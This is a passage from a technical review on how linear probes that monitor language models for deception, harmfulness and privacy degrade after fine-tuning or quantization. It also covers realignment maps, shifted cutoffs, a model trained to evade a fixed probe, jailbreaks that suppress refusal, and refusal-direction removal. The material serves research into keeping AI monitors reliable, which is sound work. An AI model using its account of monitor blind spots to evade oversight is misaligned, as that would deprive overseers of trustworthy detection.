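Researchers can repeat Rule and colleagues' comparison on checkpoints by fitting one probe to the first checkpoint, one to all the checkpoints together and one to each checkpoint separately. If the shared probe does nearly as well as the separate ones while the first probe fails on later checkpoints, a stable direction existed that the first probe did not capture. If only the separate probes work, either the direction moved too far for any single probe, or each separate probe tracks a different correlate of the concept.

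It is easy to mistake changed input for representational drift in models too. If two checkpoints write their own replies, the texts differ, so a deception probe's scores can change even if both checkpoints would process the same text identically. Running both on the same saved texts removes this problem, but it leaves out any kind of lie that only the later checkpoint tells.

Gallego and colleagues' method is harder to apply to language models. Reaching accounts for much of the activity in motor cortex, so a few principal components capture it well. Deception may account for a tiny share of the variance in a residual stream, so keeping only a few components could discard it before the alignment begins. Researchers who fit alignment maps to language models therefore need to test whether the maps preserve the concept, not just how well they fit overall.

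In other ways, models are easier to study than brains. Researchers can record every coordinate on every input, so they never lose track of a neuron or have to work from a 5% sample. They also know the weights that later layers apply to the residual stream. If a block multiplies its input by a matrix M, they can compute MΔ to find how much a drift Δ changes what the block receives, apart from the effect of rescaling. MΔ will rarely be exactly zero, because an MLP block usually has several times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions, so it completely ignores few directions, if any.

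A model's weights also change only when someone trains it. Between updates, the same input produces the same activations, apart from tiny numerical differences, so a monitor doesn't become less accurate just because time passes. But an update can bring months of change at once, whereas the adaptive decoder for the mice had to correct only a day's drift at a time. A developer who saves intermediate checkpoints can follow the change in smaller steps.

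During training, the model's later layers receive an error signal at every step, so they can adjust as the earlier layers change, much like that adaptive decoder. A deployed probe gets no error signal unless someone labels new examples for it.

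## How often a fixed probe fails after a model is updated

Several researchers have tested fixed probes on updated models with labelled examples. In some tests more than half the probes became much worse, and in others almost none did. The failure rate depends on the update, the concept and how the researchers built the probe. It also depends on whether a probe counts as working when it still ranks inputs correctly, or only when its cutoff still works too.

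### Duan's 2,520 tests

Duan trained probes on two chat models, Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B. Each probe used the activation at the prompt's last token, at one of six layers from 4 to 24. He trained five probes per layer, each on a different subset of the data, then applied them unchanged after twelve kinds of update to the models.

Five of the updates were forms of quantization, which stores a model's numbers with fewer bits so that it takes fewer resources to run. The other seven used LoRA, which fine-tunes a model with less compute by training small matrices and adding them to the original weights. Three LoRA updates taught the model to follow general instructions, to refuse unsafe requests or to remove personal information from text. Three more were the same updates with the new matrices merged permanently into the weights. The last used QLoRA to train a quantized model to refuse unsafe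 requests. Some quantized versions of Gemma didn't exist, which left 2,520 combinations of model, concept, update, layer and subset.

| Update | Tests | Median change in AUC | AUC fell by at least 0.05 | AUC ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard 8-bit and 4-bit quantization | 480 | −0.002 | 1.5% | 0% |
| Quantization of the weights only (GPTQ, AWQ) | 240 | −0.006 | 3.3% | 0% |
| Quantization of weights and activations | 120 | −0.006 | 0.8% | 0% |
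| LoRA | 720 | −0.037 | 43.3% | 13.8% |
| Merged LoRA | 720 | −0.038 | 43.2% | 13.8% |
| QLoRA | 240 | −0.057 | 53.8% | 13.8% |

The contrast holds if the limit of 0.05 is replaced with any value from 0.03 to 0.07. Across that range, fewer than 7% of the quantization tests failed, compared with more than 35% of the tests in each fine-tuning group. Duan's explanation is that quantization is designed to preserve what the model computes, whereas fine-tuning is not and can rotate the model's internal coordinates.

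LoRA and merged LoRA failed in almost exactly the same cases, so the change in the weights causes the failures, not how the company serves them. The two rows are therefore nearly one experiment counted twice. The table is based on eight separately trained updates, four for each model, and probes at neighbouring layers of one model tend to fail together. This makes the 43% figure much less certain than it would be with 720 independent tests. Duan did repeat the safety training with three random seeds, and the median changes differed by at most 0.024.

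The results also varied by concept:

| Monitor | What it distinguishes | Median AUC before | Median change | Fell by at least 0.05 | Ended below 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy | Text with and without personal information | 0.848 | −0.089 | 57.1% | 28.4% |
| Harmfulness | Harmful and harmless prompts (WildGuardMix dataset) | 0.946 | −0.024 | 35.9% | 4.3% |
| High stakes | High- and low-stakes versions of synthetic prompts | 0.983 | −0.014 | 21.0% | 4.0% |
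| Refusal-compliance | Unsafe prompts and safe ones that sound unsafe (XSTest dataset) | 0.993 | −0.005 | 7.9% | 0% |

Despite its name, the refusal-compliance monitor doesn't detect refusals. It classifies prompts by whether a model ought to refuse them.

A third of each monitor's tests were of quantization, which rarely caused a large drop, so the rates for fine-tuning alone are higher than the overall rates. Privacy probes had 360 large drops, and quantization caused 16 across all four monitors, so at least 344 of the 420 fine-tuning tests for privacy (82%) ended in a large drop. For the refusal-compliance probes, the same calculation gives between 8% and 12%.

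Duan suggests two reasons why privacy probes are fragile. First, the model may represent the presence of a phone number or address along directions in which activations vary little, so fine-tuning easily displaces them. Second, two of the seven fine-tuning updates taught the model to handle personal information differently. The second reason can't be the main one, because in a smaller set of tests, the AUC of privacy probes fell by 0.13 to 0.15 under each of three updates, including safety training.

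Retrained probes recovered a median of 98% of the lost AUC. In 12 other cases, Duan compared probes on the prompt with probes on the model's reply, and the reply probes lost more AUC (0.082 compared with 0.030). Deception monitors are usually applied to replies, so his main results may understate how much AUC they lose.

He also tried to predict which probes would fail before anyone tested them. His predictors used the type of update, the concept, the layer, the probe's original performance and measurements of the original activations, such as the distance between the two groups' averages. For types of update left out of the training data, the rank correlation between predicted and actual changes in AUC was 0.72, compared with 0.58 for the best table of past averages. For a model left out of the training data, it was 0.67, compared with 0.64, but the study had only two models, which left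 just one for training. A developer with time to recheck 30% of its probes would catch up to 38 percentage points more of the large drops by using the predictor instead of the table, but would first need a record of earlier failures to train it on.

### A turn of 35 degrees with almost no loss

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) tested much larger updates and found almost no loss. He trained probes to detect unsafe prompts on four base models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. He applied them unchanged to the developer's chat version of each model and to a distilled version, which DeepSeek had fine-tuned on 800,000 samples curated with its reasoning model R1.

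The probes were trained on XSTest, which pairs questions such as "How can I kill a Python process?" with "How can I kill a person?". Whole types of prompt were held out for testing, and activations were averaged over the last eight tokens. The difference-in-means direction turned by 17 to 35 degrees between the base models and their successors. The AUC of the transferred probes changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. On prompts from OR-Bench, a different benchmark, it changed by between −0.015 and +0.053.

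We can work out how much a turn of this size should cost. Suppose that safe and unsafe prompts form two round clouds in the new model's activations, with the same spread σ in every direction and their centres a distance D apart. A probe measures only position along its own weights. If the weights point straight from one centre to the other, the separation between the groups, in units of their spread, is d = D/σ. If they point at an angle θ to that line, the distance between the centres along the weights shrinks to D cos θ, while the spread stays the same. The old probe's separation is therefore

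d(old probe) = (D/σ) cos θ = d cos θ.

To convert separation into AUC, take one unsafe prompt and one safe one at random. If the scores follow bell curves, the difference between the two scores has an average of dσ and a spread of σ√2. The unsafe prompt therefore scores higher with probability

AUC = Φ(d/√2),

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. An AUC of 0.93 corresponds to a separation of 2.09. A turn of 30 degrees multiplies this by 0.866, which gives 1.81 and an AUC of about 0.90. Even in theory, then, a turn that looks large costs only 0.03. At 63 degrees, the average turn after reinforcement learning in a study described earlier, the AUC would be about 0.75.

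The loss that Tsatsos measured was smaller still, for two reasons. One is that cos θ gives the share of the new model's separation that the old probe keeps, and that separation was often larger than in the base model. In the distilled 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, a newly trained probe had an AUC of 0.958, compared with 0.931 for the original probe on the base model. The direction had turned by 30.5 degrees, and applying the formula to 0.958 gives 0.932, so even the full predicted loss would have left the old probe's AUC almost unchanged. An update can produce this pattern by adding a component at right angles to the old difference without removing anything, as layers often do.

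The other reason is that activations vary more in some directions than in others. If the difference between the groups turns towards a direction in which prompts also vary a lot for other reasons, a new probe gains little from that direction, and the old probe loses little by ignoring it. In the distilled 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, a new probe scored 0.881, barely above the original probe's 0.878 on the base model, and the old probe still scored 0.875 after a turn of 35 degrees. Across the four distilled models, the old probes kept 88–98% of the available separation, where the formula predicts 82–86%. Tsatsos treats this as exploratory because it rests on four model families. Among the chat models, two probes kept more than predicted and two kept less.

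To check whether the safety direction had turned unusually far, he also built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety. For 35 of them, the labels came from dividing the eight groups of test prompts into two sets of four. The labels for the other three recorded whether a prompt began with "How", contained a capitalised word after the first, or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the safety direction turned slightly more than all 35 group-based directions in three families and slightly less than all of them in the fourth. The direction for prompt length turned more than the safety direction in every family. Distillation therefore seems to turn directions in general by 30 to 35 degrees, so a turn of this size doesn't show that training changed how these models represent safety in particular.

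The probes may transfer well partly because they detect wording. On XSTest they outperformed a classifier that used only the characters in the prompt, with AUCs of 0.878–0.931 compared with 0.728. On OR-Bench, where the safe prompts also sound harmful, the probes' AUCs on the base models were 0.669–0.840, compared with 0.640 for the classifier. The margin for Llama was only 0.03. Any competent successor model must represent the words in a prompt, so a probe that relies on alarming words could survive an update even if the model's representation of harm had changed.

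### Why the two studies disagree

Duan's and Tsatsos's results differ less when we compare them on the same dataset. Duan's most stable monitor also came from XSTest, and it had a large drop in only 8–12% of fine-tuning tests. If Tsatsos's eight comparisons were independent and had the same failure rate, the chance of seeing no large drop in any of them would be between a third and a half.

Duan's limit of 0.05 also exaggerates the differences between concepts, because the same loss of separation lowers AUC less when it starts near 1. By the formula above, a probe that starts at 0.993 has to lose 35% of its separation before its AUC falls by 0.05, while one that starts at 0.848 has to lose only 19%. Converting Duan's median figures in this way suggests that, averaged over all updates, the refusal-compliance, harmfulness and high-stakes probes typically kept 88–92% of their separation and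 the privacy probes 69%. Privacy probes are still the most fragile, but the other three barely differ.

The dataset can't be the whole explanation, though. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained harmfulness probes on WildGuardMix, which Duan also used, and on Aegis, a similar dataset. They tested 16 pairs of publicly released models, two of them on both datasets, for a total of 18 comparisons. Some pairs were a base model and its chat version, and others were successive releases or training stages. No AUC changed by more than 0.006, and none of the 18 probes met Duan's definition of failure.

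The choice of layer probably isn't the main cause either. Duan counted every layer he tested, whereas Tsatsos chose the layer that worked best on the original model, as did Shire and Kim. But Shire and Kim also tested every second layer in their first nine comparisons, and only 2 of the 156 results had a large drop or an AUC below 0.70. Tsatsos tried a difference-in-means readout at every layer, and the largest loss was 0.030.

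Duan's small LoRA updates did more damage than full instruction tuning and distillation, the opposite of what their size would suggest. The choice of tokens is a more likely cause of the gap. Tsatsos averaged activations over eight tokens, and Shire and Kim averaged them over the whole prompt or the user's message. Averaging can cancel changes that affect individual tokens differently. Duan used only the last token of a prompt in chat format, which is usually part of the template that introduces the reply. The model is already preparing what to write at that point, so fine-tuning on new replies may change the activations most there. Repeating Duan's tests with averaged activations would test whether this explains the gap. If it does, developers could make their monitors more robust with almost no extra effort by averaging activations, at least when monitoring properties of the prompt.

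### Cutoffs that fail while the AUC stays the same

An update that adds the same amount to every score doesn't change the AUC but leaves the old cutoff in the wrong place. Even a modest shift can greatly change how many prompts the monitor flags. Suppose the scores of harmless prompts follow a bell curve, and a developer has set the cutoff to flag 1% of them, which is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. If an update raises every score by one standard deviation, the monitor flags 9.2% of harmless prompts. If it lowers every score by the same amount, the monitor flags 0.04% of them and also misses many more harmful ones.

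In Tsatsos's results, probes at their default cutoff of zero flagged 29–42% of the harmless but alarming OR-Bench prompts in the base models. The same probes flagged 38–68% in the distilled models, even though their AUC on OR-Bench had barely changed.

Shire and Kim directly measured how often a fixed probe fails after a model is updated, using cutoffs that flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update. The table shows six of their 18 comparisons.

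| Update | AUC before and after | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts flagged, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, base to chat (Aegis) | 0.917, 0.911 | 17.4 times | 40%, 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base to chat (Aegis) | 0.909, 0.913 | 1.6 times | 37%, 43% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B, both base models (Aegis) | 0.916, 0.916 | 3.2 times | 42%, 57% |
| OLMo-2-7B, base to supervised fine-tuning (WildGuardMix) | 0.973, 0.976 | 5.9 times | 71%, 90% |
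| OLMo-2-7B, supervised fine-tuning to preference training (WildGuardMix) | 0.986, 0.986 | 1.05 times | 83%, 84% |
| Mistral-7B chat, version 0.1 to 0.2 (WildGuardMix) | 0.978, 0.973 | 0.06 times | 74%, 37% |

The largest increase in false alarms was from 1.01% to 15.12% of harmless prompts. A developer would notice that quickly because users would complain. The change in the last row is more dangerous. It looks like an improvement because false alarms almost stopped, but the share of harmful prompts that the probe missed rose from 26% to 63%.

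In Shire and Kim's first group of nine comparisons, mostly between a base model and its chat version, the false alarm rate at least doubled in eight. In the second group, mostly between one chat model and another, it doubled in two of nine and fell by more than half in one. The researchers also changed the prompt format between the two groups, so they don't conclude that cutoffs are safer once a model has had its first round of chat training, though this is possible.

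Most of the change in the false alarm rate came from changes in the average and spread of the harmless prompts' scores. Using only the new average and standard deviation, Shire and Kim could reproduce the change in the rate to within a factor of 1.5 in 90% of 63 cases, and in 77% of the 22 cases where the rate had moved substantially. They turned this into a check that requires no new labels, in which they run a stored set of harmless prompts through the new model and estimate the false alarm rate from the average and spread of the scores. In their first group, this check caught 92% of the cases where the rate had doubled or halved, while a check based on Duan's AUC criteria caught 2%. Shire and Kim's check also correctly cleared 90% of the other cases.

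Resetting the cutoff on the same stored prompts brought the false alarm rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first group, but the monitor may still detect fewer harmful prompts than before. In Duan's tests, the share of harmful prompts detected at a 1% false alarm rate fell by a median of 10 percentage points, although the median loss of AUC was only 0.024. The 10-point figure is rough because each test set had at most about 150 harmless prompts, so a 1% rate allowed only one false alarm.

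### When the model itself has changed

Retraining a probe doesn't always fully restore its performance. In one measurement from *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, the score of a fixed probe for information in the prompt fell from 0.864 to 0.714 during reinforcement learning on code. Probes refitted at each checkpoint fell to 0.792, so refitting recovered about half the loss. The paper notes that this comparison can't distinguish rotation of the representation from loss of information. By contrast, *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* reports that a new probe can still detect a concept after a model has learned in training to evade a fixed probe.

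A fixed probe's AUC can also fall because the model now represents a distinction less clearly. In *Pre-Training Interventions, Ex Post Facto*, Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on invented documents, a common way to give a model a particular belief or behaviour for research. Before the fine-tuning, they fitted truth probes on statements about cities, translations, numbers and general facts. They then used the same probes to separate real people, companies and places from fictional and made-up ones.

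In Qwen3-14B, the probes' average AUC fell from 0.84 to 0.65 when the researchers trained the chat model directly on the documents. It fell only to 0.75 when they trained the base model instead and added the resulting weight changes to the chat model. In Llama-3.3-70B, the average AUC stayed at 0.82 or above with both methods. The Qwen probes' AUC fell less on ordinary factual statements. Without a system prompt, it fell from 0.98 to 0.90 after direct training and to 0.95 with the other method.

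The model's own answers suggest that much of the larger fall in AUC reflected a change in what the model treated as real. Before training, Qwen described nearly all the real entities as real and almost none of the made-up ones, a difference of 98 percentage points. After direct training on the documents, the difference was 40 points. A second round of supervised training, on conversations, brought it back to about 90 points, and the AUC of the unchanged probes rose to 0.91. The second round may also have moved the activations back into line with the probes, but it seems more likely that the probes had worked all along. If so, they did not need to be retrained or realigned after the first round.

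*Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* describes a monitor that uses seven directions for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. The researchers extract these directions once, from the model before fine-tuning, and never refit them. At each checkpoint, they average the activations over neutral prompts and measure how far the average has moved along each direction. A regression model then predicts how often the checkpoint will give misaligned answers. On 468 checkpoints from datasets that the regression model hadn't been trained on, the monitor had an AUC of 0.989 and missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints, defined as those with more than 6% misaligned answers.

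All of those checkpoints came from LoRA training. The same monitor still had an AUC of 0.92–0.93 on models trained with full fine-tuning, which updates all the weights, but at the old cutoff it missed about 21.5% of the dangerous checkpoints. Full fine-tuning produced most of the shift in activations within 10 steps, compared with about 60 for LoRA, so a given distance no longer corresponded to the same amount of misalignment.

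The distance activations move along the directions is also an ambiguous sign of misalignment. The researchers trained models on either dangerous or harmless answers to the same questions. The harmless answers moved Llama's activations 72% as far as the dangerous ones did, but none of the four models trained on harmless answers gave misaligned answers more than 0.5% of the time. The regression model could usually distinguish the two kinds of training by the pattern across all seven traits, which a single probe's average score can't provide.

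After a model is updated, a harmfulness probe's cutoff can be re-set on stored harmless prompts, because those prompts are still harmless. This is less reliable for a deception probe, which is meant to judge the model's own replies, because the updated model may lie in answer to prompts that it used to answer honestly. If the developer collects new replies to the old prompts, assumes that they are honest and re-sets the cutoff so that only 1% of them are flagged, the monitor will treat the new lies as normal.

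## Realigning a probe with a map between checkpoints

A new cutoff can't repair a probe whose direction has become wrong, and retraining the probe takes labels that a developer may not have. Another option is to keep the old probe and convert the new model's activations into the old model's coordinates. The developer runs the same unlabelled prompts through both checkpoints, so that every prompt has an old activation h and a new activation h′. They then fit a map that predicts h from h′, usually by choosing the matrix A and shift c that minimise

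Σ ‖h − Ah′ − c‖² + α‖A‖².

The second term penalises large entries in A so that the map doesn't fit noise. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses this formula to transfer directions between different language models and picks the α that works best on held-out sentences. Once A and c are fitted, the old probe scores Ah′ + c instead of h′. The prompts need no labels because the old activations are the targets, but the developer must keep the old checkpoint or its activations.

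### What each kind of map can undo

| Map | Changes it can undo | What it can't undo | Numbers to fit in 4,096 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shift only | A shift common to all activations | Any turn or stretch | 4,096 |
| Rotation or reflection, and shift | Also a turn of the whole space | Stretching and shearing | 8.4 million |
| Rank 64, and shift | Linear changes within 64 directions | Changes outside those directions | 0.5 million |
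| Full affine | Any invertible linear change, and a shift | Loss of information, nonlinear changes | 16.8 million |

The best rotation is the Procrustes solution used to compare whole layers. *Fair Fact-Checking* (2026), which rotates a model's activations for other languages towards its English ones, explains an advantage of allowing only a rotation and a shift. These preserve all the information in the activations, so any improvement in a readout must come from the change of coordinates and not from removing something distracting.

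An affine map can fit more closely than a rotation but be less useful. *Cross-Lingual Alignment Without Joint Training* (2026) matched monolingual language models. For all 36 language pairs, affine maps had lower squared error, but rotations were better at finding the matching item by cosine similarity, by 11 percentage points on average.

A low-rank map limits the rank of either A itself or the correction that A makes to a simpler map. A single probe reads only one direction, so rank 1 would be enough if the developer knew which direction to keep. But a map fitted to whole activations favours the directions along which they vary most, and may drop a concept that accounts for little of the variance.

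If a map stretches or shears the activations, a concept's steering vector and probe can end up pointing in different directions. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* derives a separate rule for each. If M maps old activations to new ones, a steering vector v becomes Mv, because it is added to the activations and has to change with them. Probe weights w become (M⁻¹)ᵀw, which keeps the probe's scores the same. Suppose an update turns the coordinates (length, deception) into (length + deception, deception). The steering vector (0, 1) becomes (1, 1), a turn of 45 degrees, while the probe weights (0, 1) don't change, because the second coordinate still measures deception. The two rules agree for every vector only if the map is a rotation or reflection.

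### Repairs without labels

Duan tested realignment on 216 combinations of model, monitor, update, layer and probe. He fitted one map for each model, update and layer, on prompts that he didn't use for testing. If realignment failed, he planned to recalibrate the scores, then train a small classifier on a few labels, and finally retrain the whole probe. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least half of the lost AUC or brought the AUC back above 0.70.

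The probe needed no repair in 105 cases. Realignment repaired it in the other 111, so no case required the more demanding methods. Privacy probes accounted for 51 of the repairs, harmfulness for 27, high stakes for 24 and refusal-compliance for 9.

Recovering half the lost AUC is a lenient standard, but the privacy and harmfulness probes recovered much more than that. The best realigned AUCs were 0.853–0.861 for privacy, compared with 0.855 before the update, and 0.954–0.958 for harmfulness, compared with 0.951. All four monitors shared each map, so the 111 successes are far from independent. But a shared map can't have been tailored to one concept, which makes each success more convincing.

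Duan also tried random rotations, and maps fitted to shuffled pairs, which match each new activation with the old activation for a different prompt. Both gave large negative recoveries. For example, if a probe falls from 0.855 to 0.715 after an update and a bad map lowers it further to 0.5, its recovery is

(0.5 − 0.715) / (0.855 − 0.715) = −1.5.

The map therefore has to learn the true correspondence between the checkpoints, and an arbitrary change of coordinates won't do.

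Other results are less favourable. Shire and Kim describe concurrent work that followed OLMo-3 7B and Qwen3-4B through several stages of post-training. Realignment closed much of the gap between old and retrained probes, but the realigned probe sometimes levelled off below the retrained one or did worse than the old probe without a map.

Shire and Kim's own tests show that realignment can leave the cutoff in the wrong place. The false alarm rate missed its target by more than a factor of 1.5 in all 27 cases with penalised affine maps, and in 13 with rotations. The AUC remained good in these tests, but it was already good without realignment.

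One likely reason is that regression predictions vary less than the quantities they predict. Suppose a map captures 80% of the variance in the old scores of harmless prompts. The realigned scores then spread only √0.8 = 0.89 times as widely, so a cutoff that was 2.33 standard deviations above the average is now 2.60 above it. The monitor flags 0.5% of harmless prompts instead of 1%, and probably misses more harmful ones too. Rotations don't shrink activations this way. Duan found that no probe needed its scores recalibrated, but he judged repairs by AUC, which wouldn't reveal the problem. Developers should still reset a probe's cutoff after realigning it.

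### Drift during continued training

Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found much more severe drift in small models. As a model continued training, probes matched to an earlier checkpoint fell to near chance within 1,500 steps in all three runs. Probes were also at chance on models trained from a different random starting point in all six pairs. An affine map fitted on about 7,000 pairs of activations restored the original performance in all nine cases.

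Dingeto then restricted the maps in three of these cases to find out what kind of change had occurred. Maps of rank 1 and 4 recovered almost none of the loss, and a rotation recovered about half. Recovering nearly all of it took a non-orthogonal change of rank 16 to 64. If the models had differed only by a rotation, as *Polymorphism Is Rotation* proposes, the rotation should have been enough. However, only one of the three cases is about drift between checkpoints, because the other two compared separately trained models. The models whose drift Dingeto studied had at most 160 million parameters, and a rotation could recover a different share of the loss in larger ones.

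The paper also describes a change that no map between checkpoints can repair. Dingeto trained models to bring their activations closer to reconstructions made from written explanations of those activations. The models still predicted text as well as before, but their activations lost details of the text that probes had been able to read. Newly trained probes couldn't recover those details either.

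When new linear probes fail, an affine map has to fail too, because

w·(Ah′ + c) + b = (Aᵀw)·h′ + (w·c + b).

The right-hand side is an ordinary linear probe on the new activations, so realignment can't do better than the best linear probe that could be trained on them with labels. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, refitting recovered only about half of the loss after reinforcement learning, so an affine map probably couldn't have recovered much more.

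### What identical outputs guarantee

Lee and Kondor give a theoretical reason to expect affine maps to work, but only at the final layer. A language model computes a score for every possible next token by multiplying its final activation h(x) by a matrix U. Suppose another model has activations h\*(x) and matrix U\*, and its scores are the same on every input:

U\*h\*(x) = Uh(x).

If every direction in activation space affects the scores, so that U\* has full column rank, we can solve for the second model's activations:

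h\*(x) = (U\*ᵀU\*)⁻¹U\*ᵀU h(x).

The matrix in front of h(x) is the same for every input, so one linear map converts all of the first model's final activations into the second's. The theorem also assumes that both models' activations have the same number of dimensions, that U too has full column rank, and that the first model's activations on the tested inputs span the whole space. Under these assumptions, the map is invertible and unique. If the models add a fixed offset to each token's score, the activations can also differ by a shift.

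Monitors often read middle layers, where this argument doesn't work. The layers above compute a nonlinear function, so identical outputs don't give linear equations that we could solve for a middle activation. Two models could also reach the same answer through different intermediate steps. Lee and Kondor acknowledge that the two models' middle layers may be related only approximately, or by a different kind of relation.

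The exact theorem also doesn't apply after an update that changes the model's behaviour, which is usually the purpose of an update. Lee and Kondor prove a version for small changes. If the average squared difference between the two models' scores is at most ε², some linear map predicts the second model's activations with an average squared error of at most ε²/σ², where σ is the smallest effect that a step of length 1 in any direction has on the second model's scores. If σ = 0.1, this bound is 100ε². The guarantee is therefore weakest for concepts that hardly affect the next token, such as an intention the model isn't yet acting on.

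The error is also an average over inputs. If all of it comes from 1% of the inputs, the mean squared error on those inputs is 100 times the overall mean. A model that has learned to lie on rare occasions could therefore satisfy the theorem with a small ε, even though its activations have changed a lot in the cases that a deception probe should catch.

Lee and Kondor's other main result describes what two models have in common when the same probes work on both. If we stack the weights of k probes into a matrix W, the probes' scores for an activation h depend only on the k numbers Wh. Lee and Kondor treat activations with the same Wh as equivalent, which leaves a smaller space containing just what the probes can detect. If probes on two models can produce the same set of scores on the same inputs, these smaller spaces correspond exactly, however different the rest of the activations are. But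 the theorem assumes that the same scores can be obtained from both models, which has to be tested empirically.

In one experiment, Lee and Kondor trained probes for eight concepts and aligned only the space that those probes could detect. A privacy probe that wasn't among the eight, with just 1.4% of its direction inside this space, had an AUC of 0.68 on Mistral-7B, compared with 0.93 under a map between full activations. They consider the drop useful because it shows that the eight probes don't cover privacy, which the full map's score doesn't reveal. But the privacy signal did carry over, as the full map correctly indicated. A low score under the narrower map therefore means that the probes used for alignment don't cover a concept, and the target model may still represent it.

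### Describing inputs by their similarity to reference inputs

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, avoid fitting a map. They choose a few hundred reference inputs, which they call anchors, and describe each input x by the angles between its activation and theirs:

r(x) = [angle(h(x), h(a₁)), …, angle(h(x), h(aₖ))].

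A probe on these angles has one weight per anchor, so it works on models of any width. Rotating all the activations or scaling them by a common factor doesn't change the angles, but shifting them or stretching them unevenly does. In the main version, h is one long vector made by joining the activations from every layer.

Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B have the same width and depth, but when Bakker and Louizos moved ordinary probes for unsafe replies directly from one model to the other, the average AUC was 0.497. With anchors, three of the four transfers had AUCs of 0.82 to 0.90, and the fourth had 0.43.

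They also trained XSTest probes on two Qwen models, then fine-tuned the models to refuse unsafe requests. The table shows how much AUC the original probes lost across four variants of the fine-tuning.

| Probe | Qwen2.5-3B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, one layer | 0.080–0.098 | 0.048–0.081 |
| Anchored, one layer | 0.040–0.074 | 0.065–0.130 |
| Anchored, six layers joined | 0.033–0.042 | 0.001–0.012 |

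The six-layer probes were the most robust, which may be because they combine layers, while each standard probe in this comparison read only one. Insensitivity to rotation doesn't explain their advantage, because Bakker and Louizos compared the new activations with the anchors' old activations, and rotating the new ones changes the angles between them. When they recomputed the anchors with the updated model, which makes a rotation cancel out, the single-layer probes on the 7B model lost only about half as much AUC, but the six-layer probes didn't consistently improve, and some became worse.

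A probe can fail to transfer to a model even when the concept is present there. Bakker and Louizos trained probes on other models to predict whether a solution to a mathematics problem would turn out to be correct. On GPT-OSS-20B, these probes had an AUC of 0.524, hardly better than guessing, while a probe trained on that model's own activations had an AUC of 0.787.

### Whether a working map means the same concept

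Realigning a probe with an affine map is equivalent to training a new linear probe on the new model, with the old probe's scores as labels. Least-squares regression fits each target separately, so predicting the whole old activation and then scoring it with w gives the same result as predicting the old score directly. If the realignment works, the new activations contain enough information to predict the old score for the same text. This does not establish that the concept survived and only its coordinates changed, which is the conclusion Duan draws when he describes his results as "recoverable representational drift rather than signal erasure".

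A map may reproduce a probe's old scores on a new checkpoint because the concept survived. But if those scores depended partly on wording, any model that represents the wording can reproduce part of them. Lee and Kondor measured how much a map can recover without a learned concept by transferring five monitors to a network with random weights. Four were near chance, but the monitor for harmful content had an AUC of 0.632, compared with 0.773 on Mistral-7B. Almost half of its performance above chance on Mistral therefore did not require a learned concept of harm.

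A map can also hide a real change. After Nutter and colleagues trained a Qwen model on invented documents, it described many made-up people and places as real. A map fitted on sentences about those people and places could learn to predict the original probe scores from their names. The realigned probe would then separate real from made-up entities as well as before, even though the model's answers no longer did.

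More flexible maps make this problem worse. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) discusses a proof that, if any mapping between a network's activations and the steps of an algorithm is allowed, then under minimal conditions every neural network implements every algorithm. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) demonstrates this in trained networks. Sufficiently complex maps matched networks to an algorithm for a task almost perfectly, even when the networks couldn't perform the task. Linear maps achieved a nearly perfect match only in the fully trained network, and their match improved roughly in step with the network's performance.

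Only texts outside the fitting set provide evidence that a linear map works, because in 4,096 dimensions an affine map without a penalty can generally fit 4,097 texts exactly, even if someone has shuffled the pairs. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* also recommends testing on unseen data. For a concept such as deception, the test texts should differ in kind from the fitting texts too. If researchers fit the map on neutral text and test it on labelled lies and honest replies, the map can't have learned which wordings in the deception data received high scores, so it has to carry the deception direction over along with everything else.

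This stricter test can produce false alarms. Neutral text may hardly vary along the deception direction, and the penalty shrinks such directions the most. Even if the model hasn't changed at all, the fitted map multiplies each principal component by

ns² / (ns² + α),

where n is the number of texts and s² is the variance along that component. With 7,000 texts and α = 700, a component with variance 1 keeps 91% of its length, while one with variance 0.01 keeps only 9%. The concept would seem to have faded in an unchanged model. Researchers can measure this error by fitting a map from the old checkpoint to itself and applying the probe through it.

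A rotation preserves lengths and has to fit all the coordinates together, so it can't adapt to one probe's scores as freely as an affine map can. If a rotation fitted on neutral text restores a deception probe on labelled replies, that is good evidence that the concept kept its place relative to the rest of the layer. If only an affine map fitted on deceptive text restores it, we learn little more than that the new model's activations can predict the old scores.

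Neither kind of map solves the problem of new lies, because both are trained to predict the old model's activations on the same text, and the old model may not represent that text as deceptive. If the updated model denies a fact that it has learned but the old model had not, the old activations may contain no sign of a lie for the map to reproduce.

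## Whether the direction still controls the same behaviour

If an alignment map restores a probe's scores, the concept is still readable, but the model may have stopped using it. *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety across languages, describes such a case for refusal. Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness and refusal. Under some jailbreaks (prompts written to get around safety training), models stopped refusing but could still represent the request as harmful. A harmfulness probe would work normally on those prompts while the model complied. To learn whether a direction affects behaviour, researchers have to change the activations and observe what the model does.

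### Removing a direction and adding it

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, computed the difference-in-means direction between harmful and harmless requests in several chat models and ran two causal tests on it. When they removed the component along this direction from every activation, the models largely stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added the direction, the models refused harmless ones. They concluded that the direction was both necessary and sufficient for refusal.

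The two tests measure different things. Let g be the gradient of a refusal score, which gives the rise in the score for a small step in each direction of the activation h. For small changes,

effect of adding αv ≈ α(g·v)

effect of removing u ≈ −(h·u)(g·u),

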